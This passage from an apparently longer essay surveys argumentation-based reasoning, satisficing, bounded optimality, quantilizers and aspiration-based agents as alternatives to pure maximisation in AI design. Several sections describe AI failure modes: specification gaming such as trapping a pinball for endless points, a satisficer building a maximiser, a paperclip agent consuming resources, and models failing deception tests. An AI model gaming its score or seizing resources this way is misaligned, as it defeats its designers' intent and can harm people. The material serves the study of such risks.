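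The two tests differ when an objection undermines itself. Suppose a forecaster argues that it will rain, and a sceptic replies that no argument is worth anything. Dung's definition requires the forecaster to have their own argument against the sceptic. Under Kakas's definition, the forecaster needs no further argument because the reply already attacks itself. Kakas's definition seems right here, since the forecaster shouldn't have to refute an objection that the sceptic can't consistently believe.

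### The light switch

Kakas illustrates the method with everyday reasoning about time, the subject that caused the early logics of common sense so much trouble. His theory has three types of argument:

- A *persistence* argument supports the claim that something true at one time is still true later.
- A *generation* argument supports the claim that an action has its usual effect.
- A *qualification* argument supports the claim that an action fails to have its usual effect because of some circumstance.

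Qualification arguments outweigh generation arguments, which outweigh persistence arguments. Arguments that rely on later information are stronger than those that rely on earlier information.

Suppose a light is off at six in the morning and someone turns on the switch at ten. A persistence argument supports the claim that the light is still off just after ten, and a generation argument supports the claim that it is on. The generation argument is stronger, so the light is on.

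Now suppose we learn that the building had no electricity at eight. We can use a persistence argument to infer that the power was still out at ten, and then a qualification argument to infer that the switch did nothing, so we conclude that the light is off.

Finally, someone tells us that the power came back during the morning but doesn't know when. We can argue that the light was on just after ten by assuming that the power returned before ten, or that it was off by assuming that the power returned later. Neither assumption is stronger, so each argument can be defended against the other. Both conclusions are therefore plausible, but neither is definite.

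The same rules deal with the Yale shooting problem, in which some earlier logics allowed a loaded gun to become unloaded for no reason. The only argument that the gun is empty when the trigger is pulled is a persistence argument from before it was loaded. The loading is more recent, so the gun is still loaded and Fred, the target, dies.

The light switch example also shows how much depends on having the right arguments. The power is certainly back by noon, and an ordinary lamp with its switch on lights up when the power returns, so a person would conclude that the light is on at noon, whatever happened at ten. Kakas's example contains no argument that returning power can turn on a light, so by persistence the dilemma at ten remains at noon. To fix this, someone has to think of one more generation argument and add it.

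### Explanations that people can dispute

Kakas says that with this method "explanation comes for free". The program already has the arguments behind its conclusion, so it only has to put them into words. In the last case it could report: "The light may have been off just after ten. Someone had turned on the switch, but there was no power at eight, and it may not have returned by then." It can also give the argument that the light was on, which shows the user why it didn't settle on one answer.

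A user can then dispute a particular step. Suppose an electric clock in the room restarts from zero after every power cut, and at noon it shows two and a half hours. The power must have returned at half past nine. This disproves the assumption that it returned after ten, so the argument for "off" fails, and it becomes definite that the light was on just after ten. Kakas asks for explanations that people can contest in this way. If the program had made up its reasons after reaching an answer, refuting them might not change the answer.

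### Is demonstration a special case?

Kakas also claims that argumentation includes strict deduction. His evidence is Argumentation Logic, a system he developed with Paolo Mancarella and Francesca Toni. Its arguments are sets of statements. Statements conflict if they contradict each other, and arguments made only from the given premises are stronger than those that add anything else. A statement follows if it is acceptable and its negation is not.

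For example, the premises "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet" together attack the claim that the street is dry. The only defence would be to deny one of the premises, and such a denial is too weak. The claim therefore fails, and it follows that the street is wet, as in classical logic.

The system treats proof by contradiction as a debate in which one side has to contradict itself. Suppose someone denies that it is either raining or not raining. An opponent suggests that it is raining, which would make the "either-or" statement true. The denier has to answer that it isn't raining, but that also makes the statement true, which contradicts the denial.

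Kakas reports that Argumentation Logic gives the same conclusions as classical propositional logic whenever the premises are consistent. When the premises contradict each other, every statement follows in classical logic, whereas Argumentation Logic leaves some statements undecided. For example, suppose a village barber shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves. Neither "he shaves himself" nor "he doesn't" is acceptable in Argumentation Logic, but it still gives sensible answers about everyone else in the village.

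Kakas infers from this result that demonstration is a limiting case of argument. The inference goes too far for two reasons. Propositional logic treats whole sentences as units, so it can't express Aristotle's pattern, "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Aristotle also required the premises of a demonstration to be true and to state the cause, which a valid deduction doesn't require. The theorem does show that someone who adopts argumentation needn't give up ordinary propositional deduction, which is probably the reassurance a classical scientist would want most.

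### Does it match how people reason?

Kakas and his colleagues combined this method with findings from psychology and called the result *cognitive argumentation*. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (Dietz Saldanha and Kakas, 2020) applies it to an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989. Byrne told all her participants that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library. One group heard only this rule. A second group also heard that if she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library, and a third group also heard that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library. The participants then learned one more fact and had to say what necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage of each group who drew the conclusion shown.

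| Extra fact | Conclusion | Essay rule only | With textbook rule | With library rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has an essay | She will study late | 96 | 96 | 38 |
| She has no essay | She won't study late | 46 | 4 | 63 |
| She will study late | She has an essay | 71 | 13 | 54 |
| She won't study late | She has no essay | 92 | 96 | 33 |

In classical logic, the conclusions in the top and bottom rows are valid for all three groups, but most people in the third group didn't draw them.

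The model explains this by treating an essay as a sufficient reason to study late and an open library as a necessary condition. An argument that a necessary condition has failed is stronger than an argument from a sufficient reason. Once the experimenter mentions opening hours, people can argue that the library might be closed, so "she will study late" becomes only plausible. The textbook doesn't weaken that conclusion, but it gives her another reason to be in the library, so people stop inferring from the lack of an essay that she won't be there.

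However, Dietz Saldanha and Kakas set their model a fairly easy test. If more than 90 per cent of people draw a conclusion, the model has to make it definite. If fewer do, the model has to make both the conclusion and its opposite plausible, so results of 4 per cent and 71 per cent count as the same outcome.

When Kristien Dieussaert and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2000, only 69 per cent of the first two groups drew the conclusion in the bottom row. Dietz Saldanha and Kakas suggest that more of these participants were looking for an explanation of her absence, and so thought of other reasons for it. They may be right, but a model that can fit both 92 and 69 per cent didn't predict either. It explains well which way new information shifts people's answers, but is much less informative about how many will change their minds.

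In Peter Wason's selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. In one version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only A and 7 could reveal a violation, but many people choose A and 4, or A alone. In *Cognitive Argumentation and the Selection Task* (2021), Dietz and Kakas use argumentation to explain the common choices and how they change with context. They stress that the approach is flexible. This flexibility helps it fit the choices of different groups, but also makes it harder to refute.

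For the University of Freiburg's *Syllogism Challenge 2017* (2017), entrants wrote programs to predict how people's answers to syllogisms would be distributed. The organisers compared the predictions with unpublished data using the root mean square error, which measures the typical gap between the predicted and actual shares. Kakas's best entry had an error of 0.067, or about seven percentage points, while the next team's was 0.145. *Cognitive Argumentation for Human Syllogistic Reasoning* (2019) sets out the argumentation model for these problems.

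But the organisers had given the entrants results from an earlier experiment. Submitting those results as a prediction would have given an error of 0.061 and beaten every program. Kakas's model came close to that score, which is an achievement if it did so with a few general principles. The score alone can't show whether it did, or whether the designers had fitted the model to the earlier results.

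A model can closely match a group's overall answers and still predict its individual members poorly. Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2020), in *Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research*, studied 139 people who each answered all 64 standard syllogisms, with nine possible answers to each. Always guessing the most common answer to each syllogism was right 45 per cent of the time. None of the seven psychological models they tested, which did not include Kakas's, did better. Their simulations suggested that nearly half of the answers might as well have been random for the purpose of prediction.

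All this evidence is about how people reason, and people make mistakes, such as the ones about cards and vowels. A hospital wouldn't want a diagnostic program to copy its doctors' mistakes. Kakas could reply that people can more easily follow and challenge a program that reasons as they do. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Joining arguments to language models

Dietz Saldanha and Kakas built their model into a web-based program called COGNICA. Users write rules in a restricted form of English, with "whenever" for sufficient conditions and "when" for necessary ones. Given the rules that Byrne's third group heard and the fact that the woman has an essay, the program outputs "maybe" and lists the reasons on each side.

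Few people want to write out everything they know in this form. Kakas admitted in 2025 that his theory of action and time couldn't yet support real applications, because nobody had good methods for finding the relevant arguments and judging their strength in context. He compared these methods to the mathematics that engineers needed before they could use Newton's laws. Language models might be able to find these arguments and judge their strength, since they have learned much about what usually happens and what can go wrong.

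In the newer version, LLM-COGNICA, the language model translates a policy from ordinary language into formal rules and COGNICA does the reasoning, according to ART-AI's announcement of a talk by Kakas, *Reliable Reasoning via LLMs integrated with Symbolic Argumentation with Antonis Kakas* (2026). The announcement mentions comparisons with language models working alone but gives no results. Kakas has reported that COGNICA and a language model largely agreed in their answers but could differ noticeably in their explanations. Agreement on answers is therefore weak evidence that a language model reasons by argument.

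Several other groups are working on similar designs. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) surveys these designs and describes a general plan. A language model proposes arguments and marks which ones support or attack others. Each argument links to the text it came from, so that people can check it. A separate program, the solver, then determines which arguments to accept. If a user adds, removes or weakens an argument, the solver recalculates everything that depends on it.

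In their example, a system recommends a drug based on two arguments, that the patient's symptoms match a certain condition and that the drug treats that condition well. The doctor adds that this patient has a contraindication, which attacks the second argument. The system recalculates and may now advise against the drug. The doctor could raise the same objection with an ordinary chatbot, but would have no guarantee that the new answer followed from it.

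This resembles the way Claude and Lean worked on the Riemann hypothesis, where a fallible model proposed steps and a reliable program checked them. But the check is weaker here, because a new objection may defeat an argument that has survived all the known ones, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever its author left out. The solver also can't account for objections that the language model never mentioned. Its explanation starts from the finished list of arguments, so it doesn't show why the language model chose them.

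Much of the quality therefore depends on the list, and researchers are still working on how to produce it. *CAF-Gen* (2026) uses several AI agents to enrich argument structures, and *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) is about using language models for checking. Vasileiou and colleagues cite evidence that language models do well on the separate steps of preparing an argumentative essay but get worse when they do them in sequence, because errors carry over.

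No system of this kind appears to have matched the leading models on broad tasks such as freelance projects or large software changes. Vasileiou and colleagues say current prototypes work in constrained settings. They also don't know whether inspecting and correcting a program's arguments takes people less time than doing the work themselves, or whether the resulting decisions are better. For now, argumentation looks more useful as a way to check and explain certain decisions than as a replacement for the models behind most progress.

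### Who decides which argument is stronger?

Kakas proposes argumentation partly to avoid letting one criterion dominate, but the method doesn't prevent this, because its logic allows any ranking of the arguments. The hospital choosing between three programs had a good argument for each. Program A performs best, program B has no serious weakness, and staff understand program C best. If the three arguments are equally strong, all three programs are plausible choices. If the hospital ranks arguments about performance above all others, A wins and performance is the dominant criterion.

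A defender can answer that people often know which of two particular arguments is stronger without having a general formula for weighing them. A doctor is sure that a dangerous allergy outweighs a standard recommendation without having to score either. Lawyers likewise let a specific exception override a general rule. This answer works well for exceptions, but it is less helpful for trade-offs of degree, such as how many missed cancers a hospital should accept in order to use a program that its staff can understand.

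Some of the systems in the survey therefore give each argument a number. In one common method, a claim starts at 0.5. If the argument for it has strength *s* and the argument against it has strength *a*, then the claim ends at

0.5 + 0.5 × (*s* − *a*).

Suppose a program is assessing the claim that a patient should take a drug. If the сore for the drug's benefits is 0.8 and the score for its side effects is 0.6, the claim scores 0.6. A doctor who is more worried about the side effects raises their score to 0.9, and the claim falls to 0.45. If the program recommends anything above 0.5, it no longer recommends the drug. The doctor can see and change each number, which is an advantage, but the program is weighing two criteria on a single scale.

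### Debates that take too long

With only 30 arguments, there are more than a billion possible sets. A program doesn't have to examine every set, but nobody has found a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Dietz Saldanha and Kakas call the process computationally intensive because the program has to choose among arguments at almost every step. They suggest shortcuts that people seem to use, such as trying arguments from known facts before guesses.

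Even finding the arguments can be hard. Van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil (2025), in *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds*, point out that standard theories assume a reasoner can construct every argument its beliefs allow and check each for hidden contradictions. Their own account drops both assumptions. A reasoner may put forward an argument without checking it, and an opponent can defeat it by finding a contradiction in its premises. The accepted conclusions never contradict one another, even when the reasoner has limited time.

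This is a sensible repair, and it is closer to how people argue, but it can't guarantee that the reasoner has considered every important objection. An argument may survive a short debate only because time ran out, so a program that stops early should report this to its users. Finding the exact optimum in a large problem is often just as hard, though, and engineers who seek one also have to stop early.

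### An exact theory of inexact reasoning

Kakas criticizes the earlier logics of common sense for demanding demonstrative necessity. But acceptability is also defined exactly, so once someone has fixed the arguments and their strengths, the definition determines with certainty which conclusions stand. Many of the fastest programs for finding these conclusions translate the problem into classical logic and solve it there. Kakas also reports that argumentation can reproduce essentially all the earlier logics. Where it reproduces one exactly, it gives the same conclusions and so is no more flexible.

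His best reply is that the certainty applies to the claim that "the light was on" is defensible given these arguments, not to the claim that the light was on. Probability theory similarly has exact theorems about uncertain events. This answers the charge of inconsistency. It also means that an exact theory can produce balanced, revisable conclusions, so a researcher can reach them without leaving classical science.

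### After the dilemma

Reporting a dilemma is more honest than hiding it, and can show people what they need to find out. In the case of the light, they need to find out when the power came back. But sometimes nobody can find out in time, and reporting only the dilemma then leaves out information that matters. Suppose the power was equally likely to return at any moment between eight and noon. If someone turned on the switch at ten, the chance that the power was already back is one half. At half past eleven, it is seven-eighths. The debate ends in the same tie both times, but a person deciding whether to bring a torch would want to know these probabilities.

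Other dilemmas arise even when no facts are missing. Van Berkel and colleagues describe a university that would like to send someone to conferences A, B and C. It prefers A and B to C, but it can't afford both A and B, and going to both would also leave no time for C. The remaining plans are A with C and B with C. The method shows that C, the least preferred conference, is the only definite choice, and that the cases for A and B are equally good. The university still has to book one of them, and further debate won't help unless somebody brings a new reason.

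## Can "good enough" replace "best" as the goal of design?

The university that can't decide between two conference plans could book the first one that meets its needs. Herbert Simon, who helped write the Logic Theorist, thought people make most difficult decisions this way. He later called it *satisficing*, accepting an option that meets set standards instead of searching for the best one. Kakas's demand for acceptable values on every criterion is a demand for satisficing.

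### Selling a house

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that a rational person knows every option, can rank all the outcomes and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people do this in complicated situations. He described a simpler procedure. Someone selling a house, for example, decides that $15,000 would be acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. Psychologists call such a standard an *aspiration level*.

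Settling for "good enough" can save enormous effort. Simon took two positions from the middle of a chess game and considered the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. Those moves can be played in about 10^24 sequences. A player who looked only for a clearly winning position, rather than the best possible move, could examine fewer than 100 of them.

The seller's standard rises when good offers come easily and falls when none come. A persistent seller can instead keep the same price and look for more buyers. When a choice involves several criteria, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, Simon sets a minimum for each, so nobody has to put them on a common scale. The hospital used this rule when it picked program B.

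Simon also showed how a well-informed seller could calculate the best minimum price to accept each day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day for three days, any amount between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and a seller who refuses the first two offers has to accept the third. The third offer will average $15,000, so the seller should refuse anything lower on the second day. Following that rule from the second day on yields $16,250 on average, so that is the right minimum for the first day.

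| Minimum on days one and two | Average sale price |
|---|---|
| $16,250, then $15,000 (the best rule) | $16,953 |
| $15,000 on both days | $16,875 |
| $19,000 on both days | $15,855 |
| None | $15,000 |

The rough rule in the second row costs the seller only $78 on average. To find the best rule, the seller would need to know how likely every future offer is, but real sellers don't know this. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) developed this side of Simon's work, treating rationality as a fit between the mind and its environment. A minimum of $15,000 fits these offers well, but in a town where nobody offers more than $12,000 it would only waste two days.

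In 1956 Simon applied the idea to an animal looking for food. Suppose it can make 100 moves between meals and has a one-in-ten chance of finding food on each. Its chance of starving before its next meal is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000, so it has little to gain from a cleverer search. Simon says in his autobiography that natural selection predicts only that survivors will be "fit enough", by which he means fitter than the competitors that lost (quoted in Collins 2012, *Simon's Models of My Life*).

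In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon said that decision makers can satisfice either by finding the best solution for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory one for a more realistic world. This distinction is close to Kakas's contrast between classical and dialectic science. But Simon thought that neither approach was better in general, and that people who manage factories and warehouses had good reason to use both.

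### Is it rational to settle for less?

If two equally reliable buyers offer $16,000 and $25,000 at the same time, it would be absurd for the seller to take the lower offer, even though both are above the seller's minimum. Simon answered this objection by saying that offers often arrive one at a time, and that beyond a certain point extra money may hardly matter to the seller. Neither answer gives a reason to take $16,000 when both offers are available.

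Byron (1998), in *Satisficing and optimality*, argues that people who think rationality is only about finding means to given ends can't consistently accept satisficing. A seller who wants money and knowingly takes the lower offer has chosen a worse means to that end. On this view, sensible cases of satisficing are really optimisation. Someone who accepts $15,000 to avoid months of waiting has made the best choice once the waiting is taken into account. *We Are Optimizers* argues similarly and concludes that an optimal decision needn't be perfect. According to Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing*, the philosopher David Schmidtz thinks the difference lies in why people stop searching. An optimiser stops because more searching isn't worth it, and a satisficer because the present option is good enough.

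Michael Slote is the best-known defender of the view that satisficing can be rational in itself. In *Two Views of Satisficing* (2004), he admits that this is a minority view. In an example from his earlier work, someone who has had a good lunch turns down a free snack they would enjoy, because they are fine as they are.

The example is convincing because only the person's own pleasure is at stake. A hospital that chose program B over D, which is better on every criterion, would owe its patients a better explanation. For designers, Byron's side therefore has the stronger argument, and "good enough" needs a further reason. Searching for the best option may take too much time or effort, or the criteria may have no common scale. Richardson (2009), in *Satisficing*, accepts the point about criteria but calls it "relatively banal". In AI, another reason is that the score may be wrong, and the error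 may be largest for the highest-scoring option.

### The best program for a given machine

An engineer could also keep "best" as the goal and treat the limits on thinking as part of the problem. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a definition of this kind. For a given machine, environment and utility function, a program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that runs on that machine gets a higher expected utility in that environment. Time spent thinking counts against a program because the environment can change in the meantime.

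One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a letter arrives every three seconds, and any letter the machine hasn't read by then drops into a reject bin. The designers have three reading programs:

| Program | Time per letter | Correct when finished | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 second | 80% | 80% |
| Medium | 2 seconds | 95% | 95% |
| Careful | 4 seconds | 99% | 0% |

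If these are the only programs available, the medium one is bounded optimal. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program would need two seconds per letter and would be the best choice. A program that read perfectly but took a minute per letter would be useless on either machine.

Idealised goals have a good defence. AIXI can't run on any computer, but a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others. Finding that program may be very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, a version of "good enough" within their theory of the best program. A program meets this standard if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine, however difficult the environment becomes.

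But the definition helps only with limits on calculation. The designers still choose the utility function, and if it leaves out damage to the letters, the bounded-optimal sorter may tear them.

### Choosing at random from the top few

The *quantilizer* is a design for an agent whose score can't be trusted. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its designers start with a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The program ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from those at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

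Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cut-off get a probability of zero. The program divides the probabilities of the rest by *q* so that they add up to one again, and an action exactly on the cut-off may get less. So for every action,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

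Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) × *c*(*a*).

The left side is the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from the trusted distribution. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. The proof doesn't depend on what *c* measures, so the limit also covers kinds of harm the designers never thought of. For Kakas's purposes, this is an advantage over a list of minimum standards, which protects only what is on the list.

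Suppose people would choose among 10,000 plans with equal probability, and the plan with the highest score is a disaster. A maximiser always picks it, a person picks it one time in 10,000, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks it one time in 100. But if the top 100 plans were all disasters, the quantilizer would always pick one. This is within the limit, because a person would pick one of them 1 per cent of the time, and the quantilizer can be up to 100 times as likely to do so.

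A quantilizer would have helped the editor whose program greatly overrated one essay in a thousand. The top-scoring essay out of 10,000 had an average true quality of 5.0. If the editor instead drew at random from the top 1 per cent, about a tenth of those essays would be overrated, and the average quality would be about 9.5. Drawing from the top 3 per cent would raise the average slightly, to 9.7. Taking the top-scoring essay out of only 100 would give similar protection, because no essay could then be more than 100 times as likely to win as it is to come up in a single draw.

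According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no strategy with the same limit on harm scores higher than a quantilizer. The paper also reports that quantilizers depend entirely on the trusted distribution, and that they do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, or when a quantilizer makes many choices. Suppose a trading program decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share, the trusted distribution makes both equally likely, and *q* is one half. The program can take its preferred action every time. Any particular sequence of 20 trades has a probability of about one in a million under the trusted distribution, but the program can produce it with certainty. The program at most doubles the harm if it comes from each trade separately, but can multiply it about a million times if it comes from the whole sequence.

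Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simple simulated tasks. In a pinball game, a program can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table for ever, which Carey counted as harm. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on recordings of people playing did better by the true standard than programs that maximised the flawed score. But plain imitation of the human players did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the tasks, including pinball, the only one to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

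Carey also showed that the guarantee needs a limit on how much good the score leaves out. Nurses, for example, may help patients in many ways that no score records, and a quantilizer that keeps only the highest-scoring tenth of what nurses do could lose most of that help. Taylor's proof covers harm done but not the loss of unrecorded benefits.

### Passing a target from step to step

A quantilizer still ranks actions by a single score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that keeps several quantities separate and doesn't try to maximise any of them. The user specifies which combinations of average totals are acceptable. In one example, the agent has to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each, so any mixture of ten fruits that costs no more than ten euros is acceptable.

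The agent has a model of its world and works out in advance which totals it can still reach from each situation. Then it repeats three steps:

1. It gives each action under consideration a target that the action can still meet, and chooses the actions' probabilities so that these targets average out to something within the present target.
2. It draws an action at random with those probabilities and carries it out.
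3. When it sees what happened, it sets a new target for the rest of the task. It chooses the new targets so that, averaged over everything that could have happened and including what it has already gained, the total stays within the action's target.

Suppose the agent wants ten apples on average from two market stalls. The first sells a bag of four apples and a closed crate that is equally likely to contain four or twelve. At the second stall, the agent can buy any number from none to eight.

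| First purchase | Apples so far | New target | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Crate with four apples | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Crate with twelve apples | 12 | 2 | 14 |

The target is an average of ten apples. A crate contains eight on average, so under this method the agent buys two more whatever it finds inside. Its total then averages ten but is never exactly ten. If it bought six more after finding only four, it would have ten that time, but its average would rise to 12.

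The method guarantees only the average, which is why the hospital tossed a coin between programs A and C. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions whose results vary little, which here means buying the bag. The user can also make the probability of a bad outcome one of the criteria, for instance by requiring that the agent end up with fewer than eight apples no more than 5 per cent of the time.

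Many different actions will usually meet the target, so the agent can choose a careful one. Dima and colleagues propose, for example, that it should avoid situations where it could throw its surroundings into disorder if it malfunctioned. They advise against maximising even this kind of safety measure, since that could bring back the original problem.

With several criteria, the set of reachable totals has a complicated shape, so the method replaces it with a simpler one whose corners are the results of a few fixed plans. Two criteria need three plans, whose results form a triangle, and three criteria need four. The calculations stay manageable as the number of criteria grows. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of the world behind it, as do the safety proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, and nobody has an accurate model of a hospital, let alone of everything a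 chatbot might be asked.

### Keeping many things within limits

The idea of steering by ranges is older than AI. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), pointed out that an animal stays alive by keeping quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar within certain limits. In the 1940s he built a machine of four connected units, the homeostat, to show how this could work. The machine changed its settings only when one of its needles moved too far, and then tried new ones at random until all the needles settled again. Like Simon's house seller, it stopped at the first arrangement that worked.

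In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses Ashby's idea to argue that nobody could write down a complete utility function. A shopper comparing products might care about price, safety, beauty, repairs and any number of other things. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, nobody could say exactly how elegant a product is, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. When many such quantities affect one another, there are too many possible outcomes for any computer to evaluate.

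These are good reasons to doubt any precise formula for human values. But a designer who replaces the formula with acceptable ranges still has to know which quantities need a range, and will forget some of them. Animals inherited their limits from ancestors that survived, while animals whose limits left out something vital died. AI developers can't use that method. Heylighen thinks language models avoid this problem by learning people's unstated values from text.

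It is unclear whether language models can keep many things in balance over a long task. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested this in *BioBlue*, a set of experiments that gave models long simulated tasks, such as keeping several needs close to their target levels. The models seemed to understand what was wanted and often began well. In some runs, though, they later pushed one quantity ever higher and neglected the rest, and they usually didn't recover. Nobody had trained them to maximise anything in these tasks. Newer models may do better than these older ones, but the result suggests that developers should test for balance over hundreds of steps as well as in single answers.

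Thresholds have worked better as part of training. Liu and colleagues, for example, rewarded brevity only in answers that had met a harder standard. But their method sets a minimum for one criterion, which is easier than keeping several within limits for a long time.

### Makers of maximisers

A satisficing agent might decide that the easiest way to meet its standard is to build a maximiser. A standard such as "at least 15,000 dollars" does not rule this out. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do it, because the trusted distribution makes such a plan very unlikely. If people choose it once in a million times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the plan being rare in the trusted distribution. Engineers now start programs that maximise something every working day, so a distribution based on their behaviour would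 make the plan common.

An agent with a target range can still maximise its probability of hitting that range. Bostrom imagines a machine with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it may keep checking for ever, using more and more resources. The agent that buys apples doesn't have this problem, because it aims at an average and has no reason to make success more certain than its user asked for.

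### Who sets the standard?

Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), distinguishes an absolute standard, which sets a fixed level, from a comparative one, which requires a reasonable share of the best improvement available. Suppose a clinic sees 40 per cent of its patients on time and could raise this to 60 per cent at most. If the absolute standard is 80 per cent, the clinic has to do everything it can, as a maximiser would. A comparative standard of half the possible improvement requires only 50 per cent. If the clinic were already at 85 per cent, the absolute standard would require nothing more, but the comparative one would still require half of any improvement it could make.

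Simon's moving standards are also a bad way to treat safety. A seller who can't find a buyer at $15,000 eventually accepts less, which ensures that the method finds a solution. But a company whose models keep failing a test for deception shouldn't conclude that the test is too strict. It should keep the standard and look for other options, as Simon's persistent seller does. OpenAI did something like this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and later released a different model.

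Competition makes it harder to settle for "good enough." Most customers will choose a program that scores 90 over one that scores 70, even if the second program's maker can show that 70 is enough. Simon's remark about natural selection applies here, because what counts as fit enough depends on the competitors. If one company improves, the others have to improve too, and a company that holds back because it has met a standard customers can't see may lose business without making anyone safer.

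The usual answer is a minimum standard that every competitor must meet. Car makers have to meet the same crash standards and then compete on speed, comfort and price. Each maker treats safety as a threshold and tries to do as well as possible on the rest, so "good enough" and "best" apply to different criteria in the same design. This seems more realistic than asking a whole industry to stop maximising, although someone must measure safety and enforce the minimum.

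### Does a thinking machine have to be perfect?

Some critics of AI set the standard for machines much higher than the people who build them do. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mathematically impossible. By AGI they mean a machine at least as intelligent as people, or one that copes with the world about as adequately as people do. Their argument goes roughly like this:

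1. AGI requires technology with at least human intelligence.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the human brain is one.
5. So AGI is impossible.

They mean that it will never happen, and they extend the claim to machines with the general abilities of a crow.

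In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport argues that critics who consider it impossible set too high a standard. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means copying how it works in detail, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. For example, two programs can alphabetize the same list using different steps. He thinks most AI researchers want only the results. He also argues that because people differ in intelligence, a machine needs only to get within the human range.

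Landgrebe and Smith, who oppose AGI, say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. This is Aristotle's standard for demonstration, and human drivers don't meet it either. Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total, so that 60 are better than 100 even if some are of a kind that people never cause. Kakas could fairly add that, as with the missed cancers, the total can improve while a minority suffers more harm.

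Rapaport also finds a gap in the fourth step. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that known kinds of mathematics can't model a complex system well enough, but they would need to rule out all other kinds too. They anticipate this objection and reply that the missing mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than calculus. That makes such mathematics unlikely but doesn't prove it impossible.

Progress since 2022 has done more to weaken the second step. Language models hold long conversations, write software and prove theorems, and their developers built them without emulating a brain. These systems still have weaknesses that people don't, and Landgrebe and Smith could say that none of them has general intelligence as they define it. But it is now very hard to believe that human performance in language, which they treat as necessary and sufficient for AGI, can be reached only through emulation.

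Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also sets a threshold, although a very high one. A designer who aims for "good enough" could therefore still build a superintelligence. Whether this aim makes the machine safer depends on which criteria the designer sets minimums for.

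## What do philosophers of science offer in place of a single ideal?

Scientists also have to weigh several criteria when they choose between theories. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, thought they do this without an agreed formula. If he was right, ordinary science was never as focused on a single ideal as Kakas's "classical science". Later philosophers have asked whether a formula is possible, and whether a field does better with several approaches than with one.

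### Five criteria and no formula

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn lists five qualities of a good theory. It should be accurate, and consistent with itself and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, explaining more than its author designed it to explain. It should also be simple, and fruitful, leading to new discoveries. Kuhn agrees with earlier philosophers that these criteria guide scientists but denies that they settle every choice.

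His main example is the contest between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Sun there. Accuracy didn't decide it, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Johannes Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the physics of the time relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Predicting a planet's position took about as much arithmetic in either system, but Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two.

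Even accuracy can favor different theories on different facts. The oxygen theory of burning explained the weights that chemists measured. The older theory, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

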